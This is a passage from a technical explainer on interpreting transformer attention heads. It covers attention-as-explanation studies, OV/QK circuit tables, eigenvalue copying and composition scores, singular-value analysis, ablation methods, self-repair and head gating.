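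Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had constructed them separately for each text, without changing the part of the network that computes attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

To make a fairer comparison, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with attention as different as possible from the original. This worked to a considerable extent, which supports Jain and Wallace. But they then used the attention weights to guide a simpler model that sees each word on its own. The table shows its F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, on two sentiment tasks and two medical ones.

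| Weights used as a guide | Film reviews (IMDb) | Short reviews (SST) | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Adversarial attention | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights were much more useful than the adversarial ones on every dataset except anaemia, so they do seem to contain real information about which words are important. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the weights in trained classifiers and reached a similar middle position, that attention predicts importance only noisily.

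A head label can be a weaker claim than either side was debating. "This head attends to the previous token" describes a regularity, and it can be true even if the head has no effect on any prediction. Jain and Wallace's results count against inferring from that regularity that "the model predicted this word because the head attended there", but not against the label itself.

One way to test whether a learned attention pattern matters to a model's performance is to compare it with equal weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did. In a news classification task, forcing their recurrent network to weight every position equally lowered its F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned pattern contributed little. Researchers can do the same to one head in a transformer, but a small change is harder to interpret there because other heads may supply the same information.

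Jain and Wallace also tried networks that process each word separately before the attention layer. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and importance rose from about 0.37 to 0.65. This fits the Zambian example, since attention to a word is easier to interpret when the vector there holds information only about that word. Transformers are much more like the recurrent networks, whose vectors also hold information about other words.

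### What high and low scores support

A high score supports the claim that a head regularly attends to the chosen positions on the kind of text tested. Researchers still need to examine the head's output to show that it copies, and to intervene on the head to show that the model relies on it.

A low score means only that the head doesn't often put much weight on those exact positions in that text. It may still attend to them in code, match rhymes instead of tokens, attend to the end of a word instead of its start, or act only once in a hundred tokens. "These 20 heads show the induction pattern" is therefore a much safer claim than "only these 20 heads do induction". Looking at each head's largest individual weights, as well as its average, is an easy way to find some of the heads that the average misses, and it is how "gleam" stood out.

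## What do a head's weights reveal about copying and matching?

Every score so far depends on the text the researcher chose. A head's weights are the same for all texts, so they can show what the head would write about a token that no test included. To read the weights, researchers multiply the head's matrices by the matrices that connect the residual stream to the vocabulary, which produces a table whose rows and columns are tokens.

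### The full OV and QK circuits

Write $t_j$ for the token at position $j$ as a vector with a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns it into a residual stream vector, $W_{OV}$ turns that into what the head writes, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the result into changes in the logits. Multiplying the three gives the full OV circuit:

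$$M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

Each column of $M$ stands for an attended token and lists how much each logit changes when the head puts all its attention on that token. For the head in the "red fox red" example, the table is:

| | Attending to "red" | Attending to "fox" |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the logit of "red" | 1 | −1 |
| Change in the logit of "fox" | 0 | 3 |

The head put 0.2 of its attention on the two copies of "red" and 0.8 on "fox". Mixing the columns in those proportions gives −0.6 for "red" and 2.4 for "fox", as before.

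The full QK circuit comes from putting token embeddings on both sides of $W_{QK}$:

$$S = W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$$

In this matrix, the rows are query tokens, the columns are key tokens, and each entry is an attention score before the division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the softmax is applied to each query separately. Elhage and colleagues say there is no clearly right way to put different rows on the same scale.

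With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers search for the largest entries or compute a summary. MAPS, a later framework, automates the search for chosen relations, such as the one between a country and its capital.

### What the tables show in one-layer models

In a one-layer model without MLP layers, the full circuits describe each head exactly, apart from its use of position and layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues read them as skip-trigrams, which are patterns of the form "A … B C". At token B, the head attends back to A and raises the logit of C. The full QK circuit measures how strongly B attends to A, and the full OV circuit gives the effect of attending to A on the logit of C.

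Most of the heads examined were largely devoted to copying. Attending to a token raised that token's logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens, and the heads attended mainly to tokens that could plausibly come next. Some heads partly specialised in words that the tokenizer splits differently depending on whether a space precedes them. For example, "Ralph" is a single token after a space but becomes "R" and "alph" without one. At "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph". A test that only checked whether tokens raise their own logits would miss this.

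Splitting the work between two tables also causes errors. For example, a head might attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". This helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because the head's OV circuit has no access to the query. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors, which nobody could have predicted from attention patterns alone.

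Even in these small models, a table entry can be misleading. A head may have a near-zero weight for a useful skip-trigram because another head already supplies it. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a huge linear regression, in that the algorithm is not mysterious but is far too large to keep in mind.

### The eigenvalue copying score

To find copying heads without reading billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of $M$ is a vector that $M$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that mixture of tokens raises the logits of the same mixture. The mixture might be all the plural words, for example, with negative entries for the singular ones. The copying score is

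$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. Some eigenvalues are complex, but for a real matrix these come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so the score is always real. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so it should score near 0.

Nobody needs to build the 50,000 by 50,000 table to compute this. Write $M = AB$, where $A = W_U W_O$ has 64 columns and $B = W_V W_E$ has 64 rows. If $ABv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ isn't zero, multiplying both sides by $B$ gives

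$$BA(Bv) = \lambda (Bv)$$

The vector $Bv$ can't be zero, because $A(Bv) = \lambda v$ is nonzero. So $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $BA$, which is only 64 by 64. The same argument works in reverse. All the other eigenvalues of $M$ are zero, so they add nothing to either sum.

A few small tables show what the score measures. As above, columns are attended tokens.

| OV table | Eigenvalues | Score | Effect of attending to a token |
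|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, two tokens | 1, 1 | 1 | Raises that token |
| Minus the identity | −1, −1 | −1 | Lowers that token |
| Two-token swap, [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | 1, −1 | 0 | Raises the other token |
| Three-token cycle | 1, −0.5 + 0.87i, −0.5 − 0.87i | 0 | Raises the next token in the cycle |
| "red fox" table above, [[1, −1], [0, 3]] | 1, 3 | 1 | Raises that token |
| [[1, 10], [0, 1]] | 1, 1 | 1 | Raises the first token, whichever is attended |

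The swap and the cycle are perfectly regular, but they score 0 because no token raises its own logit. A head can therefore score near 0 even if it maps countries to capitals as reliably as another head copies.

The last table shows the opposite failure. Its score is a perfect 1, yet attending to the second token raises the first token's logit by 10 and the second's by only 1. Elhage and colleagues warn that even when all of a matrix's eigenvalues are positive, attending to a token can lower that token's own logit. For example, [[3, 4], [−1, −1]] has eigenvalues 1 and 1, but attending to the second token changes that token's logit by −1. This can happen because the eigenvectors needn't be at right angles to one another, so the effect on a single token can differ greatly from the effect on any eigenvector.

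The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal, where each entry is a token's effect on its own logit. The numerator of the copying score is therefore the sum of these effects over the whole vocabulary, with rare and common tokens counting equally. Elhage and colleagues call this "copying on average". They also looked at the diagonal directly and at how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. All three measures gave consistent results in their models, though they didn't consider any of them a fully robust definition.

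The score can also change when the model's predictions don't. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so adding a constant to any column of the table doesn't affect the predictions. But subtracting 3 from the second column of the identity gives [[1, −3], [0, −2]], whose eigenvalues are 1 and −2, and the score falls from 1 to −0.33. Subtracting each column's mean before computing the score fixes this problem. It also changes the score of [[1, 10], [0, 1]] from 1 to −1, because attending to the second token raises the first token's logit by 9 more than its own, while attending to the first token raises its own logit by only 1 more than the second's.

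Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying by the eigenvalue score, and reading the tables by hand gave the same impression. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. It isn't obvious whether that should count as copying, since the head passes on properties of a word but not the word itself.

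A high copying score also doesn't show when the head copies. The LessWrong post *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character* applies the score to a small character-level model that its author trained on Nietzsche. Of the 24 heads, one scored 0.615 and the next highest 0.35. The top head's OV table suggested a rule for completing brackets, because attending to an opening bracket promoted the closing one, but the attention patterns didn't support this. In "A (B (C) D", the head attended more to the bracket that was already closed than to the one still open. On other prompts it usually attended to the character after an earlier occurrence of the current one, as an induction head does. The author used only a handful of prompts, but they were enough to rule out two interpretations that the OV table suggested.

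### Testing for matching through an earlier head

An induction head's own full QK circuit can't show whether the head matches repeated tokens, because it scores each pair of tokens without regard to what comes before them. At the second "red" in "red fox red", it gives "red" attending to "fox" the same score as it would if "fox" followed some other word.

The test therefore has to include the weights of the previous-token head that the induction head relies on. In a two-layer model without MLP layers, the residual stream at key position $j$ contains the token's own embedding plus whatever the first-layer heads wrote there. A head that attends only to the previous token writes $W_{OV}^{prev} W_E\, t_{j-1}$. Putting this into the key side of the attention score gives the term

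$$t_i^T \left( W_E^T\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{prev}\, W_E \right) t_{j-1}$$

The matrix in brackets is again a token-by-token table, with rows for the current token and columns for the token before the key. For "red fox red", the relevant entry is "red" against "red", which is on the diagonal. If tokens match themselves better than they match other tokens, the diagonal entries are large. Elhage and colleagues therefore scored matching by computing the same eigenvalue ratio for this matrix.

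"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" plots every head in a two-layer model by its copying and matching scores, and all the induction heads fall in the extreme corner where both are high. The paper argues that this result isn't circular, even though these heads were first noticed for their strong connection to the previous-token head. A strong connection could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues, and it didn't require the OV circuits to copy.

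As with copying, the eigenvalues are only a summary. The derivation also assumes an earlier head that attends only to the previous token, but the one in this model also attended somewhat to the current token and the token two back.

### Composition scores

To run the matching test, researchers need to know which earlier head's weights to multiply in. Elhage and colleagues looked for candidates by measuring how much of one head's output falls in the directions that a later head reads. They distinguished three cases, according to whether the earlier head's output affects the later head's queries, keys or values.

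$$\text{Q: } \frac{\|W_{QK}^{T} W_{OV}^{early}\|}{\|W_{QK}\|\,\|W_{OV}^{early}\|} \qquad \text{K: } \frac{\|W_{QK} W_{OV}^{early}\|}{\|W_{QK}\|\,\|W_{OV}^{early}\|} \qquad \text{V: } \frac{\|W_{OV} W_{OV}^{early}\|}{\|W_{OV}\|\,\|W_{OV}^{early}\|}$$

Matrices without a label belong to the later head. The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Query and key composition change where the later head attends. Value composition changes what it moves, so the two heads act together like a single head with its own attention pattern.

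Random matrices don't have a composition score of 0, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape. In their original diagram, the only significant composition was key composition between the second-layer induction heads and one first-layer head that mainly attends to the previous token.

The diagram turned out to be wrong because of a bug. The code reordered the matrices in each product to save time, as we did above for the eigenvalues, but reordering can change the Frobenius norm. If $A$ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and $B$ = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], then $AB$ has norm 1 and $BA$ is zero, although both products have only zero eigenvalues. The corrected diagram still has the connection to the previous-token head, but it shows more composition overall. Two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

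Composition scores become much less useful in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed them for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to interact, but these pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones.

A real connection between two heads can barely raise their composition score. For a rough calculation, suppose each head uses 64 equally strong directions out of 768. If the directions are random, the score is about 0.036. If one of the earlier head's directions exactly matches one that the later head reads, and the rest are random, the score rises only to about 0.039. Even if all 64 match, it reaches just 0.125.

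### Reading heads through singular values

Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head into its separate directions before computing the score. They used the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\, u_k v_k^T$$

Each part of the SVD reads the residual stream's component along one direction $v_k$, scales it by the singular value $s_k$, and writes the result along another direction $u_k$. The $v_k$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $u_k$. An eigenvector keeps its direction when the matrix is applied, but $v_k$ and $u_k$ can differ, so the SVD can also describe heads that turn one thing into another.

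In the calculation above, the part containing the shared direction has a composition score of 0.125 with the later head, while the other 63 parts score near 0.036. Merullo and colleagues found a similar contrast in GPT-2 small among the inhibition heads, which steer head 9.9 away from the repeated name in the task with John and Mary. One part of inhibition head 8.6 had a composition score with 9.9 five standard deviations above the average for 8.6's parts.

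They then tested whether these parts matter when the model runs. Their inhibition score is the attention that head 9.9 gives to "Mary" minus the attention it gives to the first "John". Deleting the highest-scoring part of a single inhibition head generally lowered the score by 7 to 14 percent, though deleting the one in head 7.3 did little. When they kept only the best-connected part of each inhibition head, the score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the part with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04. So the direction that a head writes most strongly is not always the one that matters for a given task.

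The method didn't work for induction. No part of the connection from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5 stood out. This may be because a signal such as "avoid the first name" fits in a single direction, while matching any token in the vocabulary requires passing on the token's identity, which takes many directions.

Merullo and colleagues also used the scores to look for unknown connections into head 9.9, and the strongest came from head 8.3. They couldn't tell from the weights what 8.3 does, so they ran the model on text to form a hypothesis. There, 8.3 attended to "pork" much more from "eating" than from "drinking". They suggest that 8.3 points 9.9 towards relevant words to copy, but their interventions to test this gave inconsistent results.

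Researchers can also multiply each written direction $u_k$ from the SVD by the unembedding matrix and list the tokens whose logits it raises most. In GPT-2 medium, many of these lists have an obvious theme. Head 22.10 has one direction for recordings, another for newspapers and another for social media. Random matrices don't produce such lists. But the method relies on people to judge whether a list has a theme. It also hasn't produced readable lists for QK circuits.

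The singular vectors can also be arbitrary. If two singular values are equal, we can rotate the corresponding pairs of vectors together and get an equally valid decomposition. If the values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can mix the two directions. Singular vectors are by definition at right angles to each other, so they can't match a set of features that aren't at right angles.

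*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examines when singular vectors correspond to the features a model uses. Assuming that each feature is a direction and that activations are sums of features, it proves conditions for alignment. It also shows the effect in a toy model with one attention head and finds that predictions that follow from alignment hold in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models. These results are a better reason to interpret singular vectors as features than readable word lists are. But several features can align with singular vectors at once only if the features are nearly at right angles to each other, so a researcher can't assume that every singular vector has a meaning.

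Other recent papers support looking inside a head without relying on the order of its singular values. *Beyond Components* reports separate computations along different singular directions of the same head, including in the task with John and Mary. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the weights of trained transformers with random matrices and finds clear differences in both the smallest and the largest singular values. Keeping only the top few directions could therefore discard something the model learned.

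### Why the tables are less exact in large models

The full circuits are calculated as if a head reads plain token embeddings and sends its output straight to the logits. Four features of ordinary language models violate or complicate these assumptions.

*Layer normalisation* subtracts the mean of each residual stream vector, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Researchers can build everything except the division into the neighbouring weights. In the first layer, they can also normalise every token's embedding in advance. In later layers, the divisor depends on the text, and it can change which key gets the highest score. If two keys would score 2 and 3 without the division, and their vectors are divided by 1 and 2, the scores become 2 and 1.5.

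*Biases* are constant vectors that many models add to queries, keys and values. With a query bias $b_Q$ and a key bias $b_K$, the attention score becomes

$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q) \cdot (W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^T W_{QK} x_j + b_Q \cdot W_K x_j + \text{terms that don't depend on } j$$

The last terms are the same for every key and cancel in the softmax. But $b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$ raises the attention scores of some keys more than others whatever the query is, and a table built only from $W_{QK}$ leaves it out. A value bias is less of a problem because attention weights sum to 1, so it adds the same vector to the head's output wherever the head attends.

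MLP layers are the most serious obstacle. They change the vector at each position before a later head reads the stream, and more of them may process the head's output before it reaches the logits. When Wang and colleagues tested whether their name-copying heads copy, they replaced the embeddings with the stream after the first MLP layer, which accounts only for that layer's changes. MLP layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues expect that analysing attention alone can explain less than the remaining third, because so many heads interact with MLP layers.

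*Rotary position encoding*, which Llama 3 and most other recent open models use, rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. The attention score then becomes

$$x_i^T\, W_Q^T\, R_{j-i}\, W_K\, x_j$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. A head no longer has one QK table but a different one for each distance. Take a query and a key that are both (1, 0), so that their score is 1 with no rotation. At a distance that rotates one by 90 degrees relative to the other, the score is 0, and at 180 degrees it is −1. A matching score from the unrotated weights can therefore be wrong for the distances at which the head actually operates. Merullo and colleagues list this as a limitation, because it prevents them from computing query and key composition cleanly. They suggest using the query and key matrices separately but didn't try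 it. Rotary encoding doesn't touch the OV circuit, so copying scores don't have this problem.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, keep the multiplication but replace the tokens. They use sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features. If feature $a$ has direction $d_a$ and strength $f_a$ at the query, and feature $b$ has direction $d_b$ and strength $g_b$ at the key, then

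$$\text{score} = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\; d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_b + \text{bias and error terms}$$

The features describe the stream that the head reads, so they already include the effects of earlier heads and MLP layers. The method can also account for layer normalisation and biases, and Kamath and colleagues say it extends to rotary encoding.

The researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku on a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends in "Aunt". The heads that carried "Sally" forward combined a general search for names with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys of those heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and suggested generic aunts' names instead. A table comparing token embeddings would not have revealed this, because the token "Sally" alone does not identify her as an aunt.

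The method loses some of the appeal of reading weights because it needs a particular text and a trained autoencoder for each layer. It also explains only one key's score at a time, although the attention a key gets depends on the scores of all the others. Kamath and colleagues still have to look through the other scores by hand to see why a head didn't attend somewhere else.

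## What does removing a head show about its role?

A head's weights show what it could write and which tokens it could match, but the model may not use either. To find out, researchers ablate the head, which means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the text. They then run the later layers on the altered residual stream and measure how much the predictions change.

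The replacement has to happen before the layer's output matrix combines the mixes from its heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared zeroing one head's part of the joined vector before this step with zeroing the same positions after it. Zeroing after it is an easy mistake, because the layer's final output is the natural place to attach the code. On a copying task, the two versions gave essentially uncorrelated results (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

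### What to put in the head's place

Researchers use four main replacements, and each answers a different question.

| Ablation | The head's output becomes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a vector of zeros | How well does the model do if this head adds nothing? |
| Mean | its average over a set of texts | How much does the model need the way this output varies between texts? |
| Resample | its output on another text, picked at random | How well does the model do if this head describes the wrong text? |
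| Counterfactual | its output on a matched prompt with one detail changed | How much does the model need that detail from this head? |

To see the difference between zero and mean ablation, we can split a head's output on text $x$ into two parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average output and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$.

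Suppose a head writes 6 when the current token is a repeat and 4 when it isn't, and each happens half the time. A later layer subtracts 5, so it normally gets +1 or −1.

| Ablation | What the later layer gets | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | always −5 | (36 + 16) / 2 = 26 |
| Mean | always 0 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 |
| Resample | +1 or −1 at random | (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 |

All three replacements remove the same information, since none of them depends on whether the token is a repeat. But zeroing also gives the later layer a value far outside anything it received in training, which causes most of the error. Zeroing doesn't cause this problem for a head whose output is normally close to zero, such as one that attends to an empty sink.

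Mean ablation has problems too. If a head writes one of two very different vectors, their average may be a vector that it never writes. The result also depends on which texts we average over. Suppose a head writes the same "look for a name" signal on every prompt in a task. If we average over those prompts, mean ablation leaves the signal in place and the head appears to do nothing, whereas zeroing the head removes the signal.

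*Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation because the versions of mean ablation it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large drop in performance after complete removal only as evidence that the model needs those heads, not as an exact measure of what they contribute.

### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a head's output can harm a model. The replacement can delete information that later layers need or insert misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. Only the harm from deletion measures the head's importance. Spoofing can occur when a resampled output makes the model treat the text as a different one. The resampled output may also conflict with the other heads' outputs and produce activations that never occur in normal use.

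Li and Janson therefore replace the head's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\; \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

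No replacement that ignores the input has a lower average loss than the best constant. A random replacement, such as a resampled output, is a mixture of constants, so its average loss is an average of those constants' losses, which can't be lower than the best constant's loss. Both replacements delete all the information the head's output carries about the input, so any extra loss from the random one must come from spoofing, which means giving later layers false information about the input.

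Li and Janson measured the loss from ablating each head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 33.0% as much loss as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. So about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing.

The choice of ablation method also changed which components ranked as important. The ranking from optimal ablation had a 0.907 correlation with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson consider the best of the earlier methods when researchers can construct suitable prompts. The ranking from zero ablation had only a 0.590 correlation with the counterfactual ranking.

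Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing completely, because every possible constant might mislead the model a little. Like mean ablation, it would also miss the role of the "look for a name" head, which would score zero because the best constant is the signal the head always writes.

### Direct and total effects

Researchers can also estimate a head's importance without removing it. *Direct logit attribution* multiplies the head's output by the unembedding matrix to find how much that output itself adds to each logit. For head $h$ and token $t$,

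$$\text{DE}_h(t) = \frac{u_t \cdot o_h}{\sigma}$$

where $o_h$ is the head's output at the position that makes the prediction, $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for $t$, and $\sigma$ is the divisor that the final layer normalisation used in the intact run. (The normalisation's other steps are built into $u_t$.) Adding up the direct effects of all heads, all MLP layers and the original embedding gives the token's logit, apart from a constant. Researchers usually subtract the average logit or compare two tokens.

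*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines two effects of ablating a component. The direct effect is the change in the logit when every other component keeps its original output. The total effect is the change when all later components recompute their outputs.

In the "red fox red" example, the head added 2.4 to the logit of "fox". Suppose a later head adds 0.6 and everything else adds 5.0. If we zero the first head, the total effect depends on how the later head responds.

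| | Intact | Later head unchanged | Later head takes over | Later head needed the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later head | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Logit of "fox" | 8.0 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Total effect | | −2.4 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

The direct effect of the ablation is −2.4 in all three cases.

Some heads have a total effect but no direct effect. For example, an induction head relies on a previous-token head that writes its output at "fox". Because it writes there, the previous-token head has no direct effect on the prediction at the second "red", but removing it disables the induction head.

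### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, ablating a layer did less harm than losing its direct effect alone would, even though ablation can also disrupt later components. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one whole layer's output with its output on other prompts, using 15 alternatives, and compared every later layer's direct effect before and after.

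In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text. They ran several models, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, and resampled one head at a time. They define self-repair as

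$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_h$$

where the first term is the total effect on the correct token's logit and the second is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 loses all of it but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the table above, it is 1.4 when the later head takes over. When the later head needed the first one, it is −0.6, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage instead.

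Researchers found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of every model family they tested, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the correct token's logit went up when they removed a head that had been raising it. We therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming a fixed share of the effect was repaired.

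### What causes self-repair?

Part of it comes from layer normalisation, without any component taking over. If removing a head shortens the final residual stream, the model divides by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that is left. With $S$ and $S'$ as the divisors before and after, and all the other components unchanged,

$$\text{new logit} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{old logit} + \Delta\text{DE}_h\right)$$

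Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head gives a new logit of 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79. The logit falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5, because the 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalisation's rescaling made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers, on the 2 percent of tokens where that effect was largest. They treat the figure as a rough indication. Zero ablation made the problem worse. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the normalisation could change in response, zeroing the head sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct effect on it had been positive. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation's divisor fixed.

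Self-repair can also occur because later components were already opposing the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This counts as 0.7 of self-repair, although nothing has replaced the head. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the MLP response to small sets of such neurons. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. These neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

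*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition, already present in the intact model, accounts for much apparent self-repair. In the task with John and Mary, all seven heads that followed the paper's predicted response to ablation were counterweights of this kind. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write a vector that partly reversed the previous layer's, and the reversal grew when they scaled up the previous layer's output. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain self-repair in that model. In models that do show it, a head's direct effect may overstate how much of its output survives.

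Some heads seem to take over when another head is removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest that an earlier component may signal that a task needs doing, and that the first capable head does it and marks it as done. Removing that head would leave the signal in place, so a later head could do the task instead. They support this idea with heads that did less when their own output was added back into their input. However, models don't seem to compensate for the removal of previous-token and induction heads, which is evidence against the idea, though Rushing and Nanda describe it as anecdotal.

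*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copying came to contribute almost nothing. Removing only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected backup heads didn't produce the backup response, so these backup heads weren't simply reacting to the loss of that input.

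It isn't clear why training would produce backups for failures that never happen in normal use. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. They speculate that training may occasionally break components, which would favor robustness. Rushing and Nanda warn that self-repair may instead be a by-product of other mechanisms, as the rescaling effect appears to be.

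### Two interchangeable heads

Self-repair is most misleading when two heads can each do the whole job. Suppose heads A and B can both copy the correct name, and the model answers correctly whenever the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's is above zero. The rest of the model lowers this difference by 1. In one version, each head always adds 2 to it. In the other, A adds 4, and B adds 4 only if A is removed.

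| Removed | Difference, both heads active | Difference, B on standby | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 | right |
| A | 1 | 3 | right |
| B | 1 | 3 | right |
| Both | −1 | −1 | wrong |

In both versions, a researcher who removes one head at a time and measures accuracy will conclude that neither head matters. Measuring the logit difference instead reveals both heads in the first version but neither in the second. Direct logit attribution finds A in the second version but misses B, because B adds nothing in the intact model.

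Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that standard tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model assume that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. A and B violate this assumption. B's importance depends on which other heads are working, so researchers who report a figure for it have to say which heads those were.

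Removing heads in pairs would work for this example, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs, and a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776. Larger groups of interchangeable heads would need far more tests. If researchers know the main heads, they can remove those first and see which other heads' effects grow. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this for the task with John and Mary, where GPT-2 small has eight known backup heads. When heads were ranked by the effect of removing each one alone, a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60 percent of the time, not much better than chance. Ranking them by how much their effects grew after the three main heads were removed raised this to 94 percent.

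Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, remove many random groups of heads. They then fit a regression that gives each head one coefficient, assuming that the effects of the important heads roughly add up. This finds heads that matter on their own with as few as 100 tests, compared with the 1,024 needed to remove each head of Llama 3.1 8B separately.

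Interchangeable heads would get low scores from this method. If heads A and B are interchangeable, accuracy might fall by 45 points, but only if both are missing. When each test removes each head independently with a probability of one in ten, B is missing in only a tenth of the tests that remove A, so the regression would estimate that removing A lowers accuracy by an average of 4.5 points.

### Causal head gating

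Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) adjust all the heads together in *Causal Head Gating*. They multiply each head's output, before the output matrix, by a gate $G$, a number between 0 and 1. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged and a gate of 0 removes it. They freeze the model's weights and use gradient descent to adjust the gates so that the model's predictions on a task improve. The method needs only example texts, not matched prompts or a hypothesis about what any head does.

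Improving the predictions opens the gates of helpful heads and closes those of harmful ones. But if a head makes no difference, nothing moves its gate, and a gate that happens to stay near 1 would make the head look useful. Nam and colleagues therefore add a weak pressure on every gate:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

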